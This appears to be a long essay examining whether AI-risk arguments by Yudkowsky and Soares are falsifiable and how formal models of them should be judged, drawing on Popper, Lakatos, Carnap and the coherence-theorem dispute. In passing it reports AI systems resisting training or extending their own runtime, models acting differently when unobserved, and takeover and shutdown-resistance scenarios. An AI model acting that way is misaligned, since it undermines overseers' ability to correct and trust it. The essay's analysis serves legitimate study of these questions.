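Yudkowsky did offer one advance prediction about AI. He said that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to give weights to outcomes and to the paths that lead to them, and to divide limited resources between competing plans by roughly multiplying those weights. He qualified this with "by default, usually, roughly", so nobody could score the prediction without first agreeing how much deviation would count against it.

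Yudkowsky also insisted that he allowed for the weakness of his evidence. He said that a person lost in a forest without a map should guess which way is north and start walking, but with less confidence than someone with a map. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so weaknesses in the theory that implied they were lost were relevant.

### Concepts that have worked elsewhere

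*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts that are mostly about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would take over the world, which they called "foom". In December 2008 Hanson made a more modest request, that people try new abstractions on nearby cases before applying them to the distant future. He complained that new abstractions are far too easy to invent. He said a physicist who proposes a new kind of matter to explain the vast empty regions of the universe should first ask where to find or make some nearby. Hanson preferred concepts from the economics of growth, because thousands of researchers had used them on other cases over several decades.

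Yudkowsky could satisfy this rule without predicting anything about AI. He would only have to show that ideas like recursive self-improvement, or his division of history into levels of optimization, had already helped people understand something they can study.

Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions testable before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers of the early Earth might not have had enough evidence to handle it well. So his rule can keep people from seeing something really new, and superintelligent AI might be as new as humans once were. Still, an observer who had correctly predicted humans from an untested idea could not have shown the others that the prediction was more than a lucky guess.

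### What counts as a test

The demand for falsifiable claims comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. General relativity ruled out any bending of starlight near the sun other than the amount Einstein had calculated, and astronomers tested this during an eclipse in 1919. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, which could explain equally well why one man would push a child into the water to drown it and why another would give his life to save the child. Since no behaviour could have contradicted Adler's theory, Popper did not count the behaviour that occurred as support for it. He did not think that untestable ideas were therefore false or worthless, since atomism was untestable for centuries before it became part of physics.

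Popper's rule is hard to apply to a single claim because, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out, an experiment tests a group of assumptions together. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine later extended the point to knowledge in general. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers could have doubted either Newton's laws or their list of planets. Some doubted the list and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Similarly, a friendly chatbot counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument only if one also assumes that its behaviour reveals its goals and that a hostile machine of its ability would already show hostility.

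But if people can always blame another assumption, they can rescue any theory. Imre Lakatos therefore proposed judging a whole series of changes to a theory. In his account, a research programme has a core that its members will not give up and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, as with Neptune. It is degenerating if they only explain away failures. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan turned out not to exist. Lakatos allowed people to stay with a degenerating programme, because it might recover, as long as they did not deny its poor record. Ngo had wanted Yudkowsky to make much the same admission.

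These distinctions help because Barnett and colleagues use "unfalsifiable" for several faults at once. An author may never have stated an argument exactly enough to rule anything out. The argument may rule out only things that nobody can observe yet. Or the author may change it after an observation contradicts it. Evidence of one fault isn't evidence of the others, and an answer to one can make another worse. For example, a defender who says that the theory was only ever about superintelligence makes the theory clearer but also harder to test.

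### Whether anyone has stated the argument

S.K., a LessWrong writer, went through the Mechanize essay point by point and thought the book's argument would fit into a few phrases. In S.K.'s summary, people cannot read an AI's mind well enough to know why it acts as it does, and training gives it goals that at best correlate with what the training rewarded. Those goals are hard to predict and would not coincide with human flourishing, so the AI would come into conflict with people and win. S.K. calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an "unfortunate quirk" that makes the arguments look worse without making them less relevant.

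The summary shows that the book has premises, but it is a reader's reconstruction, so a critic who refuted it might again be told that this was not the book's argument. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, goes further in his reply to a different review, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had also complained of getting parables instead of arguments. Harms says the book gives simple arguments and then spends many words on intuition because general readers need it most.

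His example, from the book's online material, is an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may have come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner rather than red barns, since any of these would have led it to paint the barn during training. If it became much smarter, it could pursue them in other ways. This argument doesn't mention evolution, so the objection about the genome doesn't affect it. Researchers can also test it on a small scale by training a model on a task where several goals would lead to the same behaviour, then changing the situation to see which goal it follows.

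The charge that nobody has stated the argument is therefore too strong for this step. It is fairer for the next step, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The barn example shows that a wrong goal is possible, and perhaps common, but it doesn't show how to count the possible goals or how many of the wrong ones would be lethal.

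Hanson had the same problem in 2008. He wrote a three-paragraph version of Yudkowsky's argument and asked whether it was close enough to be worth answering. In his version, a machine can rewrite its own code and hardware, its intelligence grows faster as it gets smarter, and a system with a faster growth rate always wins in the end. Yudkowsky replied with a different argument. He proposed fitting curves to the history of optimization, first by natural selection and then by human thought, and working out what happens when the process feeds its output back into improving itself. He said the curve is then either flat or explosive, depending on whether the AI is above a certain threshold. He apologized that his answer was rushed and might not make sense.

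A month later Hanson wrote that people kept asking him to return to the core of the argument, but "there's just not much there". He understood Yudkowsky to claim that an AI's capability could grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said that this didn't sound right. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude by the time the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and more growth after that. The next day he listed his positions without justifying them, which he said went "tremendously against my grain". Yudkowsky gave the figures and the list only after a month of posts, and after Hanson had attributed a wrong figure to him.

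### Waiting for machines that do not exist

Bentham's Bulldog argued that if AIs became catastrophically misaligned by default, current models should already be seriously considering takeover in their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering. Harms denied that this follows. He said such thoughts would appear if training had rewarded them, but it would not have, because a model in training cannot take over the world. They would also appear if the model were strategic enough to think of takeover itself. Harms did not think models at the time were that strategic, though he said this was changing rapidly.

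Harms does expect current models to try to gain power and avoid shutdown in small, local ways, and he thinks they already have. An "AI Scientist" built by the company Sakana altered its own environment to give itself more time to work, and Claude schemed to avoid training that would have changed its values. Harms also predicts that the first spontaneous thoughts of takeover will probably sound benevolent, such as "I need to expand my reach to the people of the world" to help them all. This prediction could fail, since the first such thoughts might be openly hostile, or models might become very strategic without having any.

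But Harms adds that even if tests found no misbehaviour, he would still not believe that language models are aligned, because human values are complex and fragile. Critics can object that if signs of scheming make the theory more credible, their absence has to make it less credible. Suppose a reader gives the theory a 50 percent chance, and thinks that researchers will see local power-seeking by a certain date with probability 0.8 if the theory is true and 0.4 if it is false. Seeing it should raise the reader's confidence to about 67 percent, and not seeing it should lower it to 25 percent. Polite conversation is much weaker evidence, because it is likely whether or not the theory is true. If its probability is 0.95 when the theory is true and 1 when it is false, seeing it should lower the reader's confidence only from 50 to about 49 percent.

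So a defender can reasonably dismiss millions of friendly chats, but not a long and competent search for scheming that finds nothing. Harms may well accept this, since someone can become much less worried about a model without believing that it is aligned.

A theory can lose support in this way even if it permits every outcome. Suppose the next generation of models could behave in four different ways and the theory treats them as equally likely. If a rival theory assigned 70 percent to the behavior that occurs, the evidence favors the rival by nearly three to one. But the rival's probabilities must also have been stated beforehand, and the two theories may still differ about stronger machines for reasons that present models cannot settle.

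Yudkowsky and Soares give a more basic reason why the decisive test is missing. People can test their ideas only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, but the ideas have to work on the first try once it can do both. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range in which people can notice and correct problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

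The two sides disagree on the factual question of whether AIs will show their dangerous behaviour while people can still stop them. S.K. suggests that they might not, because leading models probably know when someone is testing them, and a model that knows it could not survive on its own has little reason to act dangerously. If so, a safe model and a patient, dangerous one could look alike in tests. Researchers can investigate part of this now by checking whether models behave differently when they believe nobody is watching.

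If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the first try, their claim could be true even though nobody can safely test it in full. Physicists planning the atomic bomb in 1942 faced a similar claim when Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. They could not safely test this by exploding a bomb. Hans Bethe and others instead calculated how fast such a reaction could produce energy and how fast the energy would be lost, and concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. They could do this only because they had a definite mechanism with quantities to put into it. The lack of a safe test was a reason to state the danger more exactly, because they had to rely on calculation alone.

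### Changing the claim afterwards

An author can clarify an argument under questioning without evading criticism. On December 1, 2008, Yudkowsky defined a "fast" increase in AI capability as one taking "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Ten days later, he wrote that his core argument did not need such speed and that a foom lasting two years would still support it. The two statements are compatible, though together they look like a retreat, because an author can expect a fast increase and also hold that a slower one would be enough for the conclusion. The clarification also gave Hanson something new to attack. He replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. The slower version therefore depends on a premise that the faster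 version hardly needed, that the project can be kept secret, and people can look for evidence about that premise.

S.K.'s answer about "alien drives" is less satisfactory. S.K. points to behaviour that does look alien, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, then supposes for the sake of argument that AIs have human drives and says that alignment would still be no easier than preventing the Germans from embracing Nazism. That may be true, but it is a different argument for danger. If people can use both arguments, evidence that AIs are humanlike and evidence that they are alien will each seem to confirm the worry. S.K. also does not directly answer the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their old claims. Beneath that passage, S.K. comments only that nobody knows of a goal that would be safe to give an AI.

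Yudkowsky's old posts are a better place to check the charge, because he sometimes made definite predictions in them. In 2008 he didn't think anyone could predict the course of a foom mathematically, so he stuck to qualitative predictions, but he also listed outcomes that "shouldn't happen" on his analysis. One was that an AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. Another was that programmers push an AI past human level and it keeps getting smoothly smarter without ever understanding its own workings. He gave no probabilities or dates, but events could still contradict these claims.

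The posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected can also be used to check something Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021. He said Ngo had misread his old arguments about self-improvement. He had always claimed that self-improvement was a way for AI to go much further once it was advanced enough, not the way it would reach human-level generality. The posts only partly support this. In what he called the major nightmare scenario, a mind duller than its programmers improves itself to the level of a very smart human and then far beyond. He thought it less likely that programmers would do the pushing all the way to average human ability, and said that if they did, it would count against him "to some degree". But he did list this as possible, and he had already complained that Hanson's summary, in which a primitive AI fooms into a sophisticated one, was "just one entry in the bestiary, albeit a major one".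 So Ngo had some basis for his reading, and Yudkowsky had some basis for objecting to it, but "always" is too strong.

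## The case that a formal version is a replacement, to be judged by its use

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought an exact concept should be judged as a tool, made for a job the old concept does badly, rather than by how closely it matches the old one. On that view, every formal version of an argument replaces something, so differing from the original is not a serious objection to it, and people should ask whether it does its job. Both those who reject formal versions and those who demand them tend to assume instead that there is a definite argument the formal version ought to match.

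### Fish without whales

Carnap called this procedure explication. Maher's *Explication Defended* (2007) quotes a passage where Carnap first describes it as turning an inexact concept into an exact one, then corrects himself and calls it a replacement. Before building the replacement, the theorist should explain informally, with examples, which use of the old concept they have in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives the example of the logician Alfred Tarski's exact definition of truth, which covers "true" as applied to sentences but not as used in "true friend".

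Carnap listed four requirements for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to take over most of its uses, though he allowed "considerable differences". It should have exact rules of use. It should be fruitful, by which he meant useful for stating many general laws or theorems. It should also be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's best-known example is the concept of fish. The everyday concept used to include whales, which breathe air and suckle their young. Zoologists constructed a narrower concept, which Carnap called Piscis, that excludes whales. They did this because they could state more laws about the narrower group than about everything fish-shaped that lives in the sea, not because they were trying to discover what fishermen had meant. A fisherman could have truthfully objected that this was not what he meant by "fish", but that would have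 given the zoologists no reason to change their concept.

This may encourage anyone who has been told "that is not my argument." But the zoologists were not trying to refute the fishermen, whereas people who formalize alignment arguments are often trying to refute someone.

### Changing the subject

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, who preferred to study how people ordinarily use words, criticized Carnap's method in 1963. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Strawson thought that to answer a question about an everyday concept with rules for a scientific one is only "to change the subject".

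Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, illustrates this with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say only one of them is wrong. So the plate apparently has no such property, which is hard to believe. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer reading doesn't depend on anyone's sensations, and Jessica or Luke has misjudged the temperature. But we still don't know what was wrong with the reasoning about warmth, or why it looked sound.

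Carnap answered that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. Nobody, he argued, would accuse a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, a machine for cutting very thin slices, of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher rightly finds this reply inadequate, because Strawson's philosopher wants to understand the everyday concept itself, while the bacteriologist has no such interest in the pocketknife.

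Maher offers a better reply, which is to settle the question for the exact version and then return to the original. Trying to write the exact version often exposes a gap in the original claim. If the exact concept has agreed with the ordinary one in other cases, a result about the exact concept is also some evidence about the ordinary one. Someone can also translate the proof back into ordinary words and check whether it is still convincing.

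Maher illustrates this with the philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that finding something that is both F and G makes the law "All F are G" more probable. Anyone who tries to define "makes more probable" exactly soon notices that it depends on background knowledge, which Nicod had not mentioned. In an example from the statistician I. J. Good, a birdwatcher knows that she lives either in a world with 100 crows, all black, or in a world with 1,000 black crows and one white one. Each world also has a million other birds. She picks a bird at random and it is a black crow. That is about ten times as likely in the second world, so finding a black crow makes it less probable that all crows are black. Maher considered the case with no background knowledge at all, proved that an exact version of Nicod's claim is false there, and checked that the proof still made sense in ordinary words.

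This last step would help in disputes about alignment, because a critic whose theorem seems to contradict an informal argument could restate the proof in the argument's vocabulary and ask the originator which sentence is false. Pinder thinks Strawson's charge is sound when a theorist discards the concept that caused the trouble and the new one doesn't raise the same puzzle, but not when the theorist keeps both concepts and compares them. So a formalizer who wants to say something about the original argument can't put it aside once the model is finished.

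### The paradox of adequate formalization

*Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) points out that two of Carnap's criteria are in tension. A formal version has to resemble the original, or it isn't about the same thing. But it is worth having only if it reveals something the original did not, so it also has to differ. A version of Yudkowsky's argument that preserved every ambiguity would be faithful but would teach nobody anything. C. H. Langford raised a similar puzzle in 1942, when he asked how an analysis of a concept could be both correct and informative, since a correct analysis seems to repeat what people already knew.

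Dutilh Novaes and Reck accept that the formal version doesn't match the original. They point out that Carnap never required the two to be identical, and argue that the difference is exactly what makes the new version useful. They illustrate the benefits of formal methods with a formula for the price of Bordeaux. Experts judge young wine by swirling, smelling and tasting it. The economist Orley Ashenfelter instead used the summer temperature, the rain at harvest and the rainfall of the previous winter. His formula predicts prices decades ahead with more than 90 percent accuracy, much better than early prices do, which mostly reflect expert opinion. The formula leaves out nearly everything an expert knows about wine, but it predicts what the wine will be worth, which is what people were asking the experts.

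In this example the formal version keeps the question but drops the reasoning, which is fine for forecasting. A rule that ignored everything Yudkowsky says about goals would be a good rule if it predicted what advanced AI does. But it wouldn't help someone judge whether Yudkowsky's reasoning is sound, just as Ashenfelter's success doesn't show which of the taster's reasons were bad.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck don't think anyone can drop similarity to the original altogether, and their history of Greek logic shows how much a series of reasonable steps can lose. Debaters in Plato's Academy used analogies and examples as well as deductions. Aristotle then defined a deductive argument as one whose conclusion follows of necessity, which excluded the analogies and examples. The formal system in his *Prior Analytics* was narrower still and covered only arguments with two premises and sentences of a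 few forms, such as "All A is B". Each step made the subject more exact, but a debater from the Academy would have found few of his own arguments in the final system. An argument about AI can lose content in the same way when researchers turn an essay into a list of premises, and then into a model with one robot and one switch.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck also discuss the philosopher John Etchemendy's 1990 argument that Tarski's definition of logical consequence fails to capture the intuitive notion. Etchemendy didn't say exactly what that notion was, and they think this considerably hampered the debate that followed. Carnap's rules would not have required him to define it, but some examples of what it does and doesn't cover would have been a start. The originator of an alignment argument could provide such examples, even if much of their knowledge is tacit.

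### Euler's formula and its monsters

Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) examines how mathematicians revise a claim when someone finds a counterexample. It is set in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes. The class discusses Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, should equal 2. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

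The teacher has a proof. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. Only a face has gone, so the total should now be 1. Next, draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Then remove the triangles one at a time, working inwards from the border in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so the total doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as it should.

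The class then turns to solids that break the formula, which it calls monsters. A picture frame with a joint at each corner has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is 0 instead of 2. A small cube sitting in the middle of a larger cube's top face makes a solid with 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, which gives 3. Lakatos named the ways people respond to such counterexamples. Someone who has said that a machine with any goal will want to stay switched on can respond in the same ways to the example of a machine whose goal is to be shut down.

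| Response | The picture frame | The machine that wants to be shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | The formula is false. | The argument is refuted. |
| Monster-barring | A frame is not a real polyhedron. | That is not a real goal. |
| Exception-barring | The formula holds except for solids with a hole through them. | The argument holds for every goal except shutdown. |
| Lemma-incorporation | The formula holds if the surface, minus one face, can be stretched flat. | The argument holds if shutdown scores far enough below success. |

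Surrender means giving up a formula that is true of many solids. Monster-barring, the most common defence according to Campbell's *Grappling with Monsters*, keeps the wording but changes what the words mean. It can lead people to define "polyhedron" properly, but it doesn't explain why the formula failed. Exception-barring is more honest, but nobody can tell when the list of exceptions is complete. For example, the cube on a cube has no hole through it, so it refutes the version in the table.

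Lakatos thought the real improvement came from finding the step in the proof that fails. The rubber picture frame will not lie flat after losing a face. The cube on a cube fails at the next step, because the face around the small cube is a ring, and a line from its inner border to its outer one adds an edge without cutting the face in two. So the improved theorem needs a second condition, that no face has a hole in it, and a mathematician who reads it can see why each condition is there. Counterexamples such as the frame also turn out to fit a pattern. Solids with one hole through them and no ring-shaped faces all have a total of 0, and those with two holes have −2. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes Lakatos's summary, in which counterexamples become "new examples" and open up new fields of inquiry.

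The coffee robot is a similar case. A machine whose goal is to be shut down violates the calculation's assumption that shutdown scores well below success. Stating that assumption gives a reason to exclude such a machine. It also raises the question of very high scores, which Soares and colleagues answered with their second theorem.

An argument's steps are worth writing down even if the result is clumsy, because an originator who has never done so can't find the faulty step when someone produces a counterexample. He can only abandon the argument, redefine its terms to exclude the counterexample, or list exceptions.

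### Yudkowsky on impossible computers

Yudkowsky rejects many formal versions of his arguments, but he has also argued for building formal models that nobody could ever run. His *Unbounded analysis*, written for Arbital, an educational website he helped create, argues that people who can't state a program that would solve a problem in principle are "in some sense confused" about what solving it involves. It also argues that if they couldn't solve the problem with unlimited computing power, they certainly can't with a real computer.

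His example imagines Edgar Allan Poe trying to write a chess program. In 1836 Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton had to have a person hidden in it, since no machine could choose moves by itself. He was right about the person, but in 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by tracing every possible continuation to the end of the game, marking each ending as a win, loss or draw, and working backwards to find the best move. Shannon estimated that there are about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, so no computer will ever do this. Poe would not have known how to start writing a chess program, but programmers who had Shannon's method knew what their practical programs had to approximate.

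Yudkowsky says researchers are in Poe's position with AI, because they couldn't write a program for a well-disposed AI even if they had an impossibly large computer to run it on. He recommends solving pieces of the problem while assuming unlimited computing power, but he doesn't accept every solution this assumption allows. For example, an AI could decide whether to trust its successor by simulating it exactly, which would work only if the AI were bigger than the successor. He rules out this solution, even though it is correct, because the exercise is about machines that make themselves more capable. He is judging a formal model by whether it serves its purpose, much as Carnap would.

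The standard is a little awkward for Yudkowsky, who also says that he can't put part of his knowledge into words. If being unable to state a solution is a sign of confusion, being unable to state an argument could be one too. He could answer that seeing that a design will fail takes less understanding than writing one that works. That seems fair when he is rejecting a safety proposal, but it is less convincing when he says that highly capable minds will pursue their goals consistently, since that is a positive claim about how such minds work.

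### Definitions that survive pressure

John Wentworth's essay *Why Agent Foundations?* explains why some researchers think engineers cannot avoid questions such as what it means for part of the world to do optimization. As replacements for informal concepts, Wentworth wants what he calls True Names, mathematical definitions that remain adequate even when something powerful optimizes for them, as Alan Turing's definition of computation has. This is a harsh test, and most measures fail it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it.

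Wentworth's example of a True Name is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a program from leaking a secret number, which is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. She penalizes any correlation between the secret and the program's messages. The program learns to send the square of the secret, which has zero correlation with it. But anyone who receives a 0 knows the secret, and anyone who receives a 1 knows it isn't 0. Penalizing mutual information would have caught this, because the messages reveal about 0.92 of the secret's 1.58 bits. Mutual information is zero only when the message is statistically independent of the secret, so optimizing harder doesn't make the measure diverge from the actual leakage.

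Correlation is as exact as mutual information, but it fails because it is the wrong concept for the job. This supports Dutilh Novaes and Reck's view that exactness matters only when it is useful. Even the right definition covers only the variables someone thought to measure, so it could miss a program that leaks the secret through the timing of its messages.

Readers of the essay argued about how much the example shows. One said that engineers plan for tolerances and can't pretend to have perfect mathematical knowledge of their hardware. Another asked whether a single case is enough to judge the prospects of escaping Goodhart's law, and sensibly suggested looking for other measures that had turned out to be effectively perfect. Mutual information shows that some informal concepts have an exact replacement that holds up, but it is poor evidence that "human values" is one of them.

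The phrase "True Name" also suggests there is one right definition. In Carnap's approach, no replacement is the correct one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and different replacements can coexist for different purposes. Some of Wentworth's fellow researchers tend toward a similar view. One contributor to *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* argues that every scientific approach leaves out detail and nobody knows beforehand which details are safe to leave out, so the field needs several approaches at once.

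### Checking whether the conclusion follows

Biologists often build formal models for a narrower purpose, which is to check whether the conclusion of a verbal explanation follows from its assumptions. Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014), in *Not Just a Theory*, call these proof-of-concept models. The modeller writes the assumptions as mathematics and works out the result. People often ask how anyone would test such a model in the field, and Servedio and colleagues answer that the model is itself the test. If the mathematics gives a different result from the verbal explanation, that form of the explanation is wrong, but only observation can show whether the assumptions hold in nature.

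One of their cases concerns animals that help their neighbours indiscriminately, at a cost to themselves. W. D. Hamilton had suggested that this behaviour should be able to evolve if animals stay near their birthplace, because their neighbours will then tend to be relatives. For a long time biologists assumed that staying put was enough, and didn't notice that the verbal argument left out competition between those relatives. Then Taylor built a simple model in which the relatives who benefit from the help also compete with one another for the same space. In that model the two effects cancel exactly, so staying put isn't enough for the behaviour to evolve.

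In another case, a model that failed to support the original argument led to a better one. Female stalk-eyed flies prefer males whose eyes sit on very long stalks. Researchers proposed that long stalks indicated a Y chromosome that could resist a "driving" X chromosome, one that is passed to more than its share of offspring. A model showed that females with this preference would do worse than females without it, so the preference would not evolve. It also showed that the preference could evolve if long stalks went with a non-driving X chromosome and the genes involved sat close together. Biologists then looked for such a link and found that a reversed stretch of chromosome connects them.

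Servedio and colleagues divide a model's assumptions into three kinds. Critical assumptions are part of the explanation, and if they don't match what its author intended, the model "is not a true test of the verbal one". Exploratory assumptions are worth varying to see what difference they make. Logistical assumptions, such as an infinitely large population, keep the mathematics manageable, and the modeller has to make sure they don't change the outcome.

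This gives a more useful form to the complaint that a model leaves things out, which is true of every model. *A modeller's guide for biomedical discovery* describes how Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that bacterial mutations arise by chance rather than in response to a threat. They couldn't observe this directly. But if bacteria became resistant to a virus only after exposure to it, separate cultures should contain similar numbers of survivors. Chance mutations would instead produce a few cultures with huge numbers of survivors, because an early mutant has many descendants. The numbers did vary enormously between cultures. Luria and Delbrück could leave out almost all the biochemistry because neither hypothesis depended on it.

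Someone who objects that the off-switch game has only one human should therefore say whether that assumption is critical or logistical. A modeller can test this by adding a second human and checking whether the robot behaves differently.

### Whose purpose?

If a replacement is to be judged by its use, someone has to say what that use is. After astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, they could not agree whether it was a tenth planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of a planet that excluded both. The union could decide for astronomy, where the purpose was a tidy classification. Alignment has no such authority, and the people involved want different things. Yudkowsky wants people to recognize a danger in time to stop, an engineer wants an off switch that works, and a government may want a threshold that an inspector can apply. The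 coffee calculation gives the engineer a range of scores to aim for but is of almost no use to the government.

Philosophers who write about explication haven't solved this problem. Pinder ties fruitfulness to the aims of the theorist who introduces the new concept, which works well when theorists are replacing their own concepts. When the argument belongs to someone else, it lets the formalizer choose the standard and judge whether the formal version meets it. Dutilh Novaes and Reck suggest that similarity might mean continuity of purpose between the old version and the new one, but say that philosophers have explored this option least. Exactness doesn't settle the matter either, because Carnap held that whether a concept is exact enough depends on the task, as De Benedetto (2023) explains. So people still have to argue about the purpose in ordinary language, with the vagueness that the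 formal version was supposed to remove.

A formalizer's choice of assumptions is limited by what he claims for his model. If he offers it as a better way to study AI, the objection "that is not my argument" is no more damaging than the fisherman's complaint. If he says that he has refuted Yudkowsky, he has to use Yudkowsky's critical assumptions, even if others would be more fruitful. But Yudkowsky knows best which assumptions those are, and once he has seen the result, he has a motive to call the awkward ones critical. Carnap's preliminary step would prevent this if the originator of an argument listed his critical assumptions before anyone built the model, but a formalizer can only ask him to.

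## The dispute over coherence theorems

Elliott Thornley had no list of critical assumptions to work from when he attacked the coherence argument in February 2023. According to this argument, capable AI agents will act as if they maximize expected utility, because agents that don't will lose things they value for nothing. People in AI safety had been making it for about fifteen years in a variety of wordings. Thornley, a philosopher who posts on LessWrong as EJT, gathered quotations from papers and posts that relied on it and set it out in three lines:

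1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its preferences fit expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the preferences of sufficiently advanced AI agents will fit expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The commuter who pays £3 and ends up with his original bus ticket has followed a dominated strategy. People who use the argument usually add that agents whose preferences fit expected utility will gather resources and resist being switched off.

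Thornley concluded that the first line is false because no such theorem exists. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* credits the essay to Dan H. and Thornley. Yudkowsky, whom the essay quotes, replied that its author didn't seem to know the difference between a representation theorem and a coherence theorem. A representation theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can describe, while a coherence theorem, as Yudkowsky uses the term, is about what agents lose if their choices don't fit together.

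### The gap that completeness rules out

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem in the dispute. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Under the theorem, these preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms: transitivity, independence, continuity and completeness.

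Transitivity requires an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, to like X at least as much as Z. Under independence, someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water. Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. Someone who prefers £2 to £1, and £1 to death, satisfies continuity only if they would accept some risk of death, however tiny, to get £2 instead of £1.

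Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them. Thornley pointed out that an agent can also lack a preference without being indifferent, even though it still has to do something when offered both. He also pointed out that one can distinguish the two cases by adding a small bonus to one lottery.

Suppose a woman can choose between two pots, each containing ten dollars. She is indifferent between them, so if one pot had an extra dollar, she would take that one. Now suppose the choice is between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She may again have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not make her prefer it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. She may pick at random in both cases, so a single choice won't show whether she is indifferent or has a preferential gap.

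### What the theorems prove

Thornley went through the theorems that people had cited and found that none of them supplies his first line.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other sets of axioms | Any link to dominated strategies |
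| Dutch book theorems; Cox | Conditions under which degrees of belief follow the rules of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete Class Theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

The Complete Class Theorem comes closest. Suppose a walker scores 3 if she takes an umbrella, whatever the weather. If she takes nothing, she scores 5 when it is dry and 0 when it rains. If she takes a heavy coat, she scores 3 when it is dry and 2 when it rains. The coat is dominated, because the umbrella does as well in dry weather and better in rain. Taking nothing is best if the chance of dry weather is above 0.6, and taking the umbrella is best if it is below 0.6. The coat is not best at any probability of rain.

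The walker can do this calculation only because she has already put every outcome on a single scale. If she neither prefers one of getting wet and carrying an umbrella to the other nor considers them equally good, she has no scores to average and the theorem doesn't apply to her.

Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. In Thornley's view, Omohundro had overlooked completeness. A 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson does give a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. But his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so the whole project depends on whether someone can pump money out of an agent with incomplete preferences.

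### The egg, the album and the missing dollar

Let A be the egg plus a dollar, let A-minus be the egg alone, and let B be the album. The woman prefers A to A-minus, but she has no preference between B and either of them. She starts with A. A dealer offers her B for A, and since she has no preference between them, she may accept. He then offers her A-minus for B, and she may accept again. She now has the egg without the dollar. She knew about both trades from the start and could have kept the dollar by refusing them.

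Thornley replies that her preferences permit both trades but don't require either. He proposed that such an agent follow what he calls the Caprice Rule, which forbids choosing an option strictly worse than one it has previously turned down. Once she trades A for B, she has turned down A. A-minus is worse than A, so she refuses the second trade and keeps the album. She doesn't mind, because she didn't prefer A-minus to the album.

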